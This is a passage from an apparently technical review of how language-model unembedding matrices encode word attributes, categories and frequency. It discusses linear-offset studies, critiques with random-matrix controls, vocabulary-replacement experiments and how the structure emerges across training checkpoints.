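This is a good test of sharing, because directions from a random matrix would not fit held-out pairs unless the pairs had words in common. At least one list probably does repeat words. It pairs 21 things with their colours, such as "ant" with "black", and there are hardly 21 everyday words for colours. Two differences that both contain the unembedding of "black" have a cosine similarity of about 0.5 even if all the unembeddings are random.

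Park, Choe and Veitch plot the projections but don't report how much of each difference they explain, so we can't tell from their results how accurate the offsets are. After whitening, the differences between random words have a standard deviation of about 1.4 along any direction and an average squared length of 8,192. A pair with a projection of 10 would be about seven standard deviations from the average, but that projection would account for only 100 units of squared length, or about 1% if the two words were as far apart as random ones. Words like "album" and "albums" are probably closer together, which would raise the share.

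Estimates of the offset are also less accurate when they come from fewer pairs. If the true offset made up a tenth of each difference's squared length, an estimate from 63 noun pairs would have a cosine similarity of about 0.94 with the true offset, while an estimate from the four pairs of pronouns and possessives would have a similarity of only about 0.55.

Most of the 27 directions were nearly perpendicular under the causal inner product. Directions for related attributes were more similar, particularly among the verb forms and among the language pairs. Some of that similarity arises because the differences subtract the same vector. For example, "accepts" minus "accept" and "accepted" minus "accept" would overlap even if the unembedding matrix were random.

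In Llama 2, most separable attributes were also perpendicular under the ordinary dot product, although the direction from common to uncommon words overlapped with many others. In Gemma-2B, the causal inner product separated the attributes but the ordinary dot product did not. Park, Choe and Veitch suggest that Gemma's weight tying may be the reason.

### From word pairs to predictions

Park, Choe and Veitch tested whether real text moves the hidden state along these directions. They took a little over 200 French and 200 Spanish contexts from Wikipedia, each ending just before a word such as "musique" or "música". The French-to-Spanish direction, which they had computed from 35 word pairs, separated the two sets of hidden states, but the male-to-female direction didn't. The model's hidden states therefore vary along a direction that W_U shares across many translations, which is the kind of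 evidence needed to support the claim that the model uses these directions.

Park, Choe and Veitch also edited the hidden state. After "Long live the", adding a small multiple of the male-to-female vector made "queen" the top prediction, and a larger multiple pushed "king" out of the top five. Like any test that adds a chosen direction to the hidden state, this mostly measures W_U. It confirms that the offset fits this pair, but it doesn't show that the model makes such changes itself.

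*Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) provides some evidence that models build token unembeddings from shared feature directions. It studied models with 124 million to 176 billion parameters on tasks such as naming a country's capital, putting a word in upper case and forming a past tense. A key part of the mechanism was often a vector that a feed-forward layer added to the hidden state. If one added vector can turn many verbs into their past tenses, its effect through W_U must be similar for all of them, unless later layers adapt the vector to each verb.

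### Categories without an opposite

The category "animal" has no opposite with which to form word pairs. In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) therefore represent a category by a vector with a definite length. Ideally, the vector for "animal" has the same positive dot product with every animal word and zero with every other word. They estimate the vector from whitened unembeddings with linear discriminant analysis, which here gives roughly a rescaled average of the unembeddings of the category's words.

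The theory makes a prediction about categories inside other categories. If ℓ is a category's vector, then

ℓ_animal · (ℓ_mammal − ℓ_animal) = 0

The step from animal to mammal is perpendicular to the animal vector. For example, if ℓ_animal is (2, 0) and ℓ_mammal is (2, 1), the step is (0, 1). The animal and mammal vectors themselves are far from perpendicular, with a cosine similarity of 0.89 in this example. Additivity in a taxonomy means that the mammal, bird and fish vectors are each the animal vector plus their own perpendicular step. Moving a hidden state along the mammal step favours mammals over other animals but leaves its projection on the animal vector unchanged.

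Park and colleagues also predict that the vectors of several alternative categories form a simplex, which is a triangle for three categories and a tetrahedron for four.

Park and colleagues took their categories from WordNet, a database that arranges words from general to specific. The 2024 workshop version covers 957 categories in Gemma, and the later conference version covers more than 900 in Gemma and Llama 3. They report that the results support the theory. The method requires single-token words. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) points out that it therefore can't test whether a model represents "Babe Ruth" as a baseball player.

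### Nonsense categories pass too

Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, argue that almost any set of categories would pass these tests. They reran the original code on three controls:

- categories of emotion, such as joy and sadness
- five nonsense categories of about a hundred unrelated words each, one of which begins with "toaster", "penguin" and "jelly"
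- the original animal categories, with a random matrix in place of the trained unembeddings

The perpendicular steps appeared in all three. Simplices appeared for the nonsense categories and for the random matrix.

Golechha and colleagues begin their explanation with a vocabulary of six letters, a to f, in a model with at least six dimensions. Whitening then makes the six unembeddings perpendicular and equally long, so they can serve as axes. The category "blegg" contains a, b and c, and the category "lant" contains only a. The average of the bleggs is (⅓, ⅓, ⅓, 0, 0, 0) and the vector for lants is (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0). The step from blegg to lant is (⅔, −⅓, −⅓, 0, 0, 0). Its dot product with the blegg vector is zero, exactly as predicted, even though the categories are meaningless.

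Real models have more tokens than dimensions, so whitening can't make all their unembeddings perpendicular. But random vectors in Gemma-2B's 2,048 dimensions have a typical cosine similarity of only about 0.02, which makes the prediction approximately true by default. Averaging is an even simpler reason to expect it. If each category's vector is the plain average of its words' vectors, and subcategories divide those words between them, the dot products of the category's vector with the steps to its subcategories average exactly zero, weighted by subcategory size. This holds for any vectors. Linear discriminant analysis doesn't compute a plain average, but it comes close enough for the same tendency to appear.

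The simplices are no more informative, because three points form a triangle unless they lie on a line, and random points in thousands of dimensions never do.

The emotion control is the weakest of the three. Golechha and colleagues expect words for joy to have negative projections on the sadness vector, since joy and sadness are opposites, but the projections are around zero. Park and colleagues' definition requires projections around zero, because a word for joy lacks the sadness feature. The nonsense categories and the random matrix are much harder to answer, because they show that perpendicular steps and simplices are not evidence that training has organised the unembeddings by taxonomy.

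Plots of a category's own words can mislead in a similar way. Suppose we average 100 random unembeddings in 2,048 dimensions and project every word onto the result. Those 100 words will score about 4.5 standard deviations above the rest of the vocabulary on average, merely because they were used to compute the direction. A reader of the post by Golechha and colleagues raised this problem about the original plot of animals, because mammal words help determine both the animal and mammal directions.

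Testing on held-out words would avoid this problem, because those words aren't used to compute the direction. Golechha and colleagues don't report such a test for their controls. Their critique therefore doesn't rule out a real animal direction, but showing that one exists requires evidence other than right angles.

Another suitable control is to shuffle the unembeddings randomly among the words. Choe and colleagues included this kind of control in 2025 when they presented the same hierarchy results, comparing the similarities between Gemma-2B's category vectors with distances in WordNet. Since "mammal" and "animal" share words, their vectors would be similar even after a shuffle, so only additional similarity in the real matrix is evidence of a taxonomy.

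*Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) traces the hierarchy to the statistics of text. It predicts that in word2vec, the earlier principal components separate the broad branches of WordNet and later ones separate the finer branches, and it reports the same pattern in language models. It concludes that the hierarchy is real and robust but need not come from exactly perpendicular concept directions. Because principal components are dense, a hierarchy of this kind doesn't require sparse sums.

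### Rebuilding words from a base and an offset

A stricter test is to delete the unembeddings of inflected words and see whether a model still works with sums in their place. Reif, Kaplan and Schwartz do this in *Vocab Diet* (2025) to free space in the vocabulary. They counted about 24,600 English words among the tokens of GPT-4's tokenizer. Excluding capitalised, inflected and derived forms leaves about 14,300 base words.

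To replace a token such as "walked", Reif and colleagues add a past-tense offset to the vector for "walk". They compute the offsets separately for input embeddings and unembeddings, in each case as the average difference between pairs of words. On the output side, the logit becomes

logit(walked) = h · w_walk + h · o_past

They first gave a model the summed vector in place of a token, in a prompt that leads it to repeat the word, and checked whether it wrote the right one. The table shows the results for Llama 3 8B when they read the summed vector directly, before any of the model's layers had processed it.

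| Change to the base word | Words with their own token | Correct | Words without their own token | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plural noun | 800 | 92% | 3,400 | 30% |
| Third-person verb ("walks") | 100 | 90% | 300 | 64% |
| "-ing" form | 200 | 83% | 3,200 | 17% |
| Past tense | 600 | 71% | 2,900 | 9% |
| Comparative adjective | 30 | 40% | 400 | 3% |
| Capital letter | 6,000 | 80% | 8,400 | 72% |
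| Derived word ("walkable") | 51 | 31% | 31,400 | 0% |

Most scores were higher after the first ten layers had processed the vector. The score rose to 56% for plurals without their own token and to 29% for past tenses, but stayed near zero for derived words.

The words with their own tokens also helped determine the offsets. This hardly matters for 800 plurals, but it does for rare endings. Both words ending in "-ic" were rebuilt correctly, but each had contributed half of the offset used to rebuild it. For words without their own token, the same offset worked only 4% of the time. Those words are a demanding test, because the model has never received them as single vectors and must also spell them out from several tokens.

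All of these scores concern input embeddings. Llama 3 8B has separate matrices for input and output, so the scores are weak evidence about W_U. They also measure whether the model recognises a sum, not how close the sum is to the original vector. A model can correct errors in its input over many layers, whereas an error in an unembedding directly changes the logit.

### What the replacement costs

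Reif and colleagues then used offsets for both the input and output vectors of three English-language models. They removed about 10,000 tokens each from Llama 3 8B (about 8% of its vocabulary) and OLMo-2-7B, and 7,800 from Qwen2.5-7B. They trained the offsets further on about five million tokens of text to keep each model's predictions close to the original ones, while the base words and all internal layers stayed fixed. They excluded derived words and restored the original vectors of words that had failed the input test.

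The table shows the change in benchmark scores in percentage points. The model selects from given answers in the seven choice tasks, but in TriviaQA and SQuAD it must write an answer that exactly matches the correct one.

| Model | Average of seven choice tasks | TriviaQA | SQuAD | Average of all nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | +0.7 | −8.3 | −3.6 | −0.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.1 | −5.4 | −5.5 | −1.3 |
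| OLMo-2-7B | −0.5 | −8.6 | −9.3 | −2.4 |

Reif and colleagues describe the overall performance as comparable, and the averages support that. But choosing between a few given answers rarely depends on whether "walked" has a higher logit than "walk" and every other token. When the model has to write the words itself, it loses between 3.6 and 9.3 points. Tests in Arabic, German, Russian and Spanish showed the same pattern, with losses of 2.2 to 5.2 points in reading comprehension with written answers and changes of at most 1.2 points on the other two tasks.

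The damage seems to come mainly from replacing the unembeddings. Restoring the words that had failed the input test improved the average score by 1.6 points when offsets replaced both kinds of vector, but had no effect when they replaced only the input embeddings. Reif and colleagues suggest that the model's last layers still compute differences between a base word and its other forms, but that the reduced matrix limits how well the model can distinguish them.

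One such limit is that pairs of words with the same offset must also have the same logit gap in any given context. After "The meeting will take place in", a good model should prefer "May" to "may" but "the" to "The". A single offset for capital letters makes this impossible. Exact answers to trivia questions are often capitalized names, which may be one reason TriviaQA scores fall so much.

The replacement also saves few directions. A small set of shared offsets replaces roughly 10,000 unembeddings, but every base word still has its own vector, leaving a dictionary of about 118,000 entries for Llama 3's 128,256 tokens. In the version published in 2026, Reif and colleagues free 10% to 40% of vocabulary slots, partly by using the scheme from the start of training. They also train small adaptation modules, which makes those results less informative about the unembeddings that ordinary training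 produces.

### Inflection, capital letters and taxonomy

The claim is best supported for regular inflection. Plural and verb offsets fit held-out pairs in Llama 2's unembeddings, and models keep most of their performance when such offsets replace thousands of tokens. But the fit is approximate, since scores on written answers drop even when the offsets are trained and the worst words are left out. Accuracy for each inflection is known only on the input side, where it is higher for plurals than for past tenses, and lower still for comparatives.

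Capitalisation is also additive for most words. Its input offset generalised better than any other to words without their own token, at 72%. The exceptions, such as "May", are predictable from meaning, so explaining them requires additional features, not just a better estimate of the offset.

Llama 2 may be a favourable case for both attributes. Reif and colleagues compared 13 models and found that offsets worked best in those with small English vocabularies (8,000 to 10,000 words), such as Llama 2, and worst in those with about 40,000 English words, such as Gemma-2-9B. Weight tying made the difference larger. The comparison used input embeddings, and the models differ in other ways, but it suggests that a model with more tokens for inflected forms learns more of those forms individually.

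The evidence for taxonomy is weaker. Countries and their capitals have a shared offset in Llama 2, and the country directions that He and colleagues found in Ministral's city names also point to shared categories. But the perpendicular steps that seemed to confirm a full hierarchy also appear for nonsense, and no comparable replacement test has used category vectors. *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces* (Feucht, Wallace and Bau, 2025) found that sums of hidden states in Llama-2-7B, such as "Athens" minus "Greece" plus "China", led to the right word 47% of the time. Using certain attention heads to isolate the part of each hidden state that carries meaning raised accuracy to 80%. Unembeddings also have to encode both meaning and spelling, so plain differences between them may hide semantic offsets that a similar separation would reveal.

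## When during training does shared structure appear in the unembeddings?

Before training, every unembedding is a random vector, and "cat" is no closer to "cats" than to "France". Any shared directions in the finished matrix must therefore have formed during training. The developers of a few open models have released *checkpoints*, which are copies of the weights from many points in training, so researchers can look for when these directions formed. The untrained checkpoint is a useful control because its unembedding matrix has the same dimensions as the finished one but no shared structure.

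In *Learning to Read Out*, He and colleagues follow the unembeddings of four models through training: Pythia-160M, Pythia-1B, Pythia-6.9B and OLMo-2-7B. This is a second paper by largely the same team as *Sparse Readout Prism*. Their evidence about when word categories appear is stronger than their evidence that the unembeddings are sparse sums.

### One dictionary for all checkpoints

Separate SAEs for each checkpoint would find partly different features, so no one could say whether a plural direction at step 1,000 already existed at step 500. He and colleagues instead fit one dictionary to 32 checkpoints at once, a method they call *parameter-trajectory crosscoding*. It has four steps:

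1. **Normalisation.** At each checkpoint, they subtract the average row from W_U and scale the matrix to a standard size.
2. **Encoding.** An encoder takes a token's rows from all 32 checkpoints and computes one number for each feature. This number, the token's *code* z(t,f), is the same at every checkpoint.
3. **Decoding.** Each feature has 32 directions, one for each checkpoint s, which can differ in length as well as orientation. The feature contributes z(t,f) D_f(s) to the token's row at checkpoint s.
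4. **Gating.** A contribution counts only if its length is above a threshold that the dictionary learns for that feature.

Suppose a plural feature has a threshold of 0.5, and the codes are 2 for "cats" and 1 for "dogs". When the plural direction has length 0.1, the contributions are 0.2 and 0.1, so neither token has the feature. At length 0.3 they are 0.6 and 0.3, so only "cats" has it. At length 0.6 both tokens have it. If the direction later shrinks, "dogs" loses the feature first.

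During training, a penalty discourages using many features per token. This penalty is about the same for a large contribution as for a moderate one, so it shrinks coefficients less than an L1 penalty does.

Under this design, the coefficients of "cats" and "dogs" are in the ratio 2 to 1 whenever both tokens have the plural feature, so the dictionary can't describe a token gradually catching up with others that acquired the feature earlier. A feature also keeps its number even if its direction changes completely, so feature 500 at step 0 may be unrelated to feature 500 at the end.

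The method comes from earlier work on hidden states. *Crosscoding Through Time* (Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut, 2025) compared Pythia-1B after 1, 4 and 286 billion tokens of training and found that features changed from detecting single tokens, such as the fragment "-ans", to detecting groups, such as nouns formed from verbs. Unlike a dictionary for hidden states, a dictionary for unembeddings needs only the weights and covers every token in the vocabulary.

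### Hundreds of features per token

He and colleagues report that each token uses between 1.17% and 2.26% of the features. These percentages make the representation sound sparser than the counts do. The last column of the table gives the result of the earlier formula for normal noise with the same k and d.

| Model | Width d | Directions m | m as share of V | Features per token k | k as share of d | Explained variance | Noise, coordinate axes |
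|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 768 | 24,576 | 49% | 287 | 37% | 92% | 85% |
| Pythia-1B | 2,048 | 24,576 | 49% | 517 | 25% | 86% | 73% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 4,096 | 32,768 | 65% | 742 | 18% | 81% | 62% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 4,096 | 32,768 | 33% | 558 | 14% | 85% | 53% |

In all four models, the dictionary fits better than the coordinate axes fit noise, but worse than the ceiling for a dictionary of its size. That ceiling ranges from about 87% for OLMo to over 99% for Pythia-160M. These noise figures are for a single matrix, whereas a crosscoder has the harder task of fitting 32 matrices with one set of codes.

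For Pythia-160M, He and colleagues also trained dictionaries with 8,192 directions, which explained 78% of the variance across all checkpoints. Their reported ranges imply that such a dictionary explained at least 63% at step 0, when the unembedding matrix was still random, so a dictionary can achieve much of this fit without any shared features.

Fit also depends heavily on dictionary size. In Pythia-1B, the explained variance rose from 63% with 8,192 directions to 78% with 16,384 and 86% with 24,576. The smallest dictionary used 375 features per token, and the coordinate axes capture 62% of the variance in noise with that many features. He and colleagues fitted every dictionary to the whole vocabulary, so they could not test the fit on held-out tokens.

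The comparisons with other methods don't settle the question. Principal component analysis needs roughly 1,360 to 1,660 dense components to match the dictionary in Pythia-1B, but sparse sums also beat dense ones on noise. If the variance were spread evenly over the 2,048 dimensions, capturing 86% of it would take about 1,760 components. The real matrix is not far from that, so uneven variance, a possible explanation for good fits elsewhere, can't explain much of the fit here.

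In Pythia-160M, separate SAEs with 8,192 directions fitted each checkpoint about as well as the crosscoder, but they used 925 to 1,150 features per token, compared with about 204 for the crosscoder. Those SAEs are a weak baseline because 768 features are enough for an exact fit.

The best evidence of sparsity comes from increasing the sparsity penalty. When He and colleagues did this for the 8,192-direction dictionary on Pythia-160M, the number of features per token fell to about 23, and the dictionary still explained 53% of the variance. With 23 terms, the coordinate axes capture only 19% of the variance in noise. A dictionary fitted to noise could capture at most about 43%, or about 52% if it also memorised as many rows as it could, and real training would probably fall well short of that. Some sparse structure must therefore be present, although clusters of near-duplicates such as "dog"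 and "Dog" may account for part of it.

He and colleagues also ran a replacement test on text in English, Russian and Chinese. At the end of training, the reconstructed matrix kept the top token the same for 70% of predictions in Pythia-1B and 69% in Pythia-6.9B. It lowered the probability of the correct token by an average of about 21% and 30%, respectively. Both models' predictions therefore depend a good deal on what the dictionaries leave out.

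### An early reorganisation

To find out when the unembeddings change most, He and colleagues measured six kinds of change between neighbouring checkpoints. These include changes in the lengths of feature directions, in where they point, and in which features are strongest. They combined the six into a score that is high only when several kinds of change happen together.

In all three Pythia models, the score identified steps 512 to about 1,600 of 143,000, or 0.4% to 1.1% of training. The significance test shifted each of the six curves in time by a separate random amount, 200 times. This preserves the shape of each curve but removes any alignment between their peaks. The p-value was 0.005 for Pythia-160M and Pythia-1B, the lowest that 200 shifts allow, and 0.04 for Pythia-6.9B.

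The window for Pythia-6.9B is also less stable. When He and colleagues repeated the analysis on random resamples of its features, they got the same window in 222 of 400 cases, compared with 370 for Pythia-160M. In OLMo-2-7B, the highest score came between steps 9,000 and 28,000, or 1% to 3% of the first training stage, but random shifts produced comparable scores too often for the result to be statistically significant (p = 0.12).

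The result doesn't depend much on the choice of dictionary. Of 21 dictionaries for the Pythia models, 20 gave the same window and one gave the next window. The movement of the ten strongest principal directions, which is measured without a dictionary, also peaked early, between steps 128 and 512. But the timing is coarse because the dictionaries cover only two checkpoints inside the window, at steps 512 and 1,000.

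At most 2% of features in the Pythia dictionaries reach their greatest length in this window, which suggests that it is not when shared features appear. Most features peak between steps 16 and 128 or, in the two smaller models, late in training. The main change during the window is that early features shrink. In Pythia-160M, the features that peaked by step 128 were still at 98% of their greatest length at step 256, but at only 29% by step 3,000.

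Some of those early features may reflect the random starting values rather than language. The dictionary has to reconstruct the random matrix at step 0 as well as the trained ones, and features that help it do so would shrink as training overwrites those values. He et al. suggest instead that early features may record a stage when the model predicts tokens mostly from their overall frequency. In a dictionary for Pythia-1B that began at step 256, only 0.02% of features were strong early and then decayed, compared with 24% in the main dictionary. This result fits either explanation, since the random start and the frequency stage both fall within the first few hundred steps.

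The share of features with each kind of history also changes with the settings:

| Dictionary | Early, then decaying | Persistent | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M, 24,576 directions | 43% | 7% | 50% |
| Pythia-160M, 8,192 directions, weak sparsity penalty | 46% | 1% | 53% |
| Pythia-160M, 8,192 directions, strong sparsity penalty | 7% | 83% | 10% |
| Pythia-1B, 8,192 directions | 41% | 22% | 37% |
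| Pythia-1B, 24,576 directions | 24% | 64% | 11% |
| Pythia-6.9B, 32,768 directions | 0% | 98% | 2% |

The dictionary with the strong penalty uses about 23 features per token, so it is the closest to the claim about sparse sums. In this dictionary, 83% of features are persistent, meaning their vectors stay long throughout training, though they may change direction. With a weaker penalty on the same matrix, about 1% are persistent. He et al. interpret these shares only qualitatively. We can't use them to say when a typical feature appears, because the answer depends more on the penalty than on the model.

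### When the rows acquire word categories

In a separate experiment, He and colleagues measured when meaningful structure appears, without using a dictionary. They took 35 broad WordNet categories, such as nouns for animals, each with at least 20 tokens. For each category, they trained a linear classifier, or *probe*, on two thirds of the rows of W_U and tested it on the rest. They scored it by balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on members and on non-members, so guessing gives 50%.

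In Pythia-160M, the median accuracy over the 35 categories rose from 49.9% at the start of training to 87.4% at the end. For 33 of them, the largest gain between neighbouring checkpoints came between steps 128 and 1,000. By step 1,000, all 35 had risen at least five points above their starting accuracy, and they remained at least that far above it for the rest of training.

A probe could succeed without learning anything about meaning. Animal nouns may be shorter or more common than other tokens, for instance, and "Dog" is easy to classify once "dog" is in the training set. He and colleagues ran four controls:

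- A probe that received only each token's frequency, length, row length, spacing and type was less accurate at the median than the probe on the full rows from step 512 onwards.
- Random sets of tokens, matched to a category on the same properties, were harder to classify. By step 512, 33 of the 35 real categories were above the 95th percentile of these sets, and by step 1,000 all of them were.
- The same numbers of categories passed a test against labels shuffled among tokens with similar properties.
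- When all forms of a word had to go on the same side of the split, final accuracy fell only to 84.1%. One category, nouns for relations, dropped to chance at every checkpoint, so its earlier success had come entirely from variant forms.

The timing was similar in Pythia-1B, where the median category became detectable at step 512. He and colleagues didn't run the first three controls on that model.

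This is good evidence that unembeddings share meaningful directions, because the probe was tested on held-out tokens. A direction learned from some animal words picks out other animal words, and this result can't come from the random starting values. But it isn't evidence of sparse sums, since a linear probe would also succeed if animal words merely lay near each other or differed from other words along a few dense principal components. The probe also picks out many non-members. If a category has 50 members and the probe is 87% accurate on both members and non-members, it picks out about 44 members along with about 6,500 of Pythia's 50,000 other tokens. Most of those other tokens should have a coefficient of zero in the claimed equation.

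Papadimitriou and Prince (2025), in *Vocabulary embeddings organize linguistic structure early in language model training*, used a different measure on two larger models, Pythia-12B and OLMo-7B. They correlated the distances between word embeddings with external information about the words, including human similarity ratings for word pairs from the SimLex dataset. In Pythia-12B, the correlation with SimLex settled within 10,000 steps, about 7% of training. Correlations with part of speech and verb class peaked around 15% of the way through training, then levelled off slightly lower. They report most results for input embeddings but found that unembeddings behave similarly.

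These dates are later than the first 1,000 steps because they mark when the structure is nearly complete, whereas the WordNet dates mark when it becomes detectable. The WordNet results also improved gradually. At step 512, median accuracy was 17 points above the level that random categories rarely exceed, and by the end of training it was 27 points above.

*Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (Wang, Mallinar and colleagues, 2026) finds a similar schedule for hidden states. The paper measures how strongly the training loss depends on directions that encode properties such as part of speech and noun category. In Pythia-1B, this dependence mostly peaked between steps 64 and 1,000.

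### What changes afterwards

The vectors keep changing long after these correlations have settled. Papadimitriou and Prince looked for pairs of words whose input embeddings became more similar between steps 20,000 and 142,000. The top pairs were nearly all rare technical nouns and their plurals, such as "neutrino" and "neutrinos" or "qubit" and "qubits".

If unembeddings are additive, those of "neutrino" and "neutrinos" should be similar, because the plural should be the singular plus a fairly small plural component. But for rare words this similarity appears late in training, well after the model has learned many common plurals. A dictionary fitted at step 20,000 would therefore miss much of what rare singular-plural pairs eventually share.

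Some of the random initialization also survives training. Among the 1,000 most common words, only the top 100 ended training with a pattern of distances unrelated to their initial one. Less frequent words kept more of their initial pattern. The effect may be weaker in W_U, because softmax adjusts every unembedding at every position, whereas an input embedding changes only when its token occurs in the text. If the effect does occur in W_U, part of a rare token's unembedding is noise from initialization that shared features can't explain.

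### Eight features for "is" and "are"

He and colleagues also tested whether a prediction depends on particular features. They gave 320 prompts to Pythia-1B, such as "The keys to the cabinet", after which the model should rank "are" above "is". They took the hidden states from step 1,000 and scored them with the crosscoder's reconstruction of the final unembedding matrix. On half of the prompts, they found the eight features that contributed most to the correct choice. They then removed those features from the reconstructed matrix and tested it on the other half.

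| Reconstructed matrix | Correct verb preferred |
|---|---|
| All features | 90.0% |
| Without the eight features | 48.7% |
| Only the eight features | 93.8% |
| Without eight random features of similar size, use and sign | 93.1% |

Eight of the 24,576 features are therefore enough to make this choice, and without them the matrix performs no better than chance. Eight is much closer to "a few meaningful terms" than the 517 features in an average token.

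However, the model never combines early hidden states with a reconstructed late matrix, and the result of combining them depends on how the two happen to line up. The final matrix without reconstruction gave the correct choice on 92.5% of the prompts, but this fell to 56.6% after He and colleagues rotated the matrix to match the step-1,000 matrix as closely as possible.

In another edit, which avoids the mismatch, they removed the eight directions from the hidden states and scored what remained with the model's own matrix from step 1,000. Accuracy fell from 78.1% to 50.0%, although the edit removed at most 1% of the hidden state's length. This is better evidence that the model uses these directions than pushing the hidden state along them would be, because the prompts themselves had moved it that way.

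Both tests compare only "are" with "is", so the result concerns a single difference between two unembeddings. Showing that the eight features are shared would require evidence that removing them also disrupts the choice between "have" and "has" or "run" and "runs". Not every task depended on so few features. For prompts like "Adam and Ryan went to the store. Adam gave the pen to", where the right answer is "Ryan", removing the top eight lowered accuracy only from 42.9% to 39.4%, and 4,387 features contributed in favour of the right answer.

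### A faster learning rate moves the date

A hidden state can contain information that the unembeddings don't yet reflect. At step 512 of Pythia-6.9B's training, a probe on the hidden state correctly classified the subject as singular or plural 93% of the time, but the model chose correctly between "is" and "are" only 50% of the time. By step 2,000, both were at 100%. Replacing the step-512 unembedding matrix with one from another intermediate checkpoint didn't help, so the hidden states also had to change.

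A later matrix can do better at next-token prediction in general. Across Wikipedia text in nine languages, applying Pythia-1B's step-1,000 matrix to hidden states from step 256 lowered the loss by 1.50 nats, making the correct token about 4.5 times as probable on average. Only 2.3% of that text was in English, Pythia's main training language. On the English part, the same swap raised the loss by 0.73 nats, and the best matrix from any checkpoint lowered it by only 0.05 nats.

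He and colleagues tested whether the timing depends on how fast the unembeddings learn by training three models with 31 million parameters that differed only in the learning rate of W_U. The median feature reached its greatest length at step 128 with a quarter of the normal rate, step 64 with the normal rate and step 32 with four times the rate. In a fourth model, they halved the warmup, the initial period when the learning rate rises to its full value, and the median peak stayed at step 64. Warmup ends during Pythia's reorganisation window, but this result is no evidence that the end of warmup sets the timing.

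Quadrupling the learning rate only halved the time. Simple theories of learning order would predict a fourfold reduction if nothing else changed, but in these models the hidden states were still being learned at the usual rate. Training the matrix faster gave a much lower loss early on, but when He and colleagues stopped at 10 billion tokens, the losses of all four models were within 0.06 nats of each other.

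Each model was trained only once, and W_U made up about 42% of the parameters, compared with about 10% in Pythia-1B, so the effect could be smaller in models of normal size. Even so, the timing of step 1,000 applies to Pythia's training recipe, and another recipe could shift it without changing the finished model's loss much.

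## What in the unembeddings does a sparse sum describe badly?

Training also gives the unembeddings structure that doesn't look like a short list of features. Most rows share a large vector, every token has a frequency, the months form a cycle, and some tokens almost never occur in the training data. The equation can fit nearly all of this, because its coefficients can take any value and the dictionary can always grow. But fitting each of these has a drawback, such as longer sums, more directions, or directions that don't quite match their labels.

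### The vector that most rows share

In *Representation Degeneration Problem in Training Natural Language Generation Models*, Gao, He and colleagues (2019) examined a translation model with a tied matrix. Nearly every pair of word vectors had a positive cosine similarity, so the vectors lay in a narrow cone.

Their explanation is that training moves the correct token's unembedding towards the hidden state and every other unembedding away from it. Rare tokens are almost never correct, so their unembeddings all move away from nearly every hidden state.

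*Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam* (Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk, 2025) shows that this explanation is incomplete, because the movements should cancel. Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the first is correct. Gradient descent moves their unembeddings by amounts proportional to 0.3h, −0.2h and −0.1h, which add up to zero, so the average unembedding does not change.

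Most language models train with Adam, an optimiser that divides each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradients. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk found that this size is roughly proportional to the square root of a token's frequency. For the same gradient, a token that is a hundred times rarer therefore takes a step about ten times as large. If the third token is that much rarer than the others, its movement changes from −0.1h to −1.0h, and the total changes from zero to −0.9h. Because the total is no longer zero, the average row drifts away from the origin over many steps.

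In tied models with 125 million to 2.6 billion parameters, the mean of the unembedding rows was 40% to 82% as long as a typical row after training with ordinary Adam. It was only 1% to 14% as long with a version of Adam that uses the same scale for every row. In the four largest comparisons, the test loss differed by less than 0.02 between the two optimizers, so the models performed about as well without most of this shared vector.

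At 82%, the shared vector can account for up to two thirds of the rows' squared length. It also hides similarities in meaning. In the models with up to 760 million parameters, the vectors' cosine similarities correlated with human ratings of word similarity at 0.03 to 0.16 with ordinary Adam and at 0.55 to 0.58 with the modified version.

A single constant vector in the decoder absorbs the drift, so it isn't a serious objection to factorisation. In *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining*, Stollenwerk, Lokrantz and Hertzberg (2026) subtracted the average row after every training step, in both tied and untied models. This made training more stable at high learning rates, because smaller logits cause fewer rounding errors. They attribute the drift to the matrix's output role, so it should matter more for unembeddings than for separate input embeddings. Its size may vary a lot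 between models. *Kronecker Embeddings* reports that, of six recent models, GPT-OSS-120B has the most unevenly spread token embeddings, about 60 times as uneven as the next model's.

### Every token has a frequency

Subtracting the average row doesn't remove differences between rows that are related to token frequency. *Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head* (2023) found that words' projections onto a direction in GPT-2 small's output embeddings correlate well with their frequency.

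In *The Direction of Ignorance*, Liu, Arora and colleagues (2026) found such a direction in the unembeddings of Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Pythia models with 0.4 to 405 billion parameters. They looked for a vector whose dot product with each unembedding equals the logarithm of the token's frequency, up to a constant. If the hidden state were this vector, the model would give each token a probability equal to its overall frequency, regardless of the preceding text.

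They measured the error on a scale where 0 is an exact match and 1 is no better than treating all tokens as equally common. Trained matrices scored low and untrained ones scored close to 1. The untrained matrices serve as a control, because a fit with many adjustable numbers can match some of the variation by chance. With 4,096 adjustable numbers and 90,000 tokens, though, a regression on random rows would explain only about 5% of the variance in log-frequency.

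An on-or-off feature would describe frequency badly. Suppose log-frequencies are spread evenly over a range of 12, so that the most common token is about 160,000 times as common as the rarest. If we divide the tokens into "common" and "rare" and give each group a single value, the error in a logit can reach 3. The model would then make some tokens 20 times too probable or too improbable when it relied on frequency alone. A graded coefficient has no such error, but every token needs one:

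w_t = μ + β_t d_freq + Σ α(t,f) d_f + r_t

Here μ is the average row, d_freq is the frequency direction, and β_t is positive for common tokens and negative for rare ones. One extra term per token adds little when the dictionaries for current models already use 256.

However, a vector that can be used to read frequency from the unembeddings doesn't have to be one of their components. For example, if the unembeddings are sums of the directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), each with its own coefficient, then the dot product of an unembedding with (1, −0.75) is exactly the coefficient of the first direction, even though (1, −0.75) points in a different direction. Liu and colleagues also found a clear frequency gradient in the top two principal components of every model they studied, which makes it more likely that the unembeddings contain a large frequency component.

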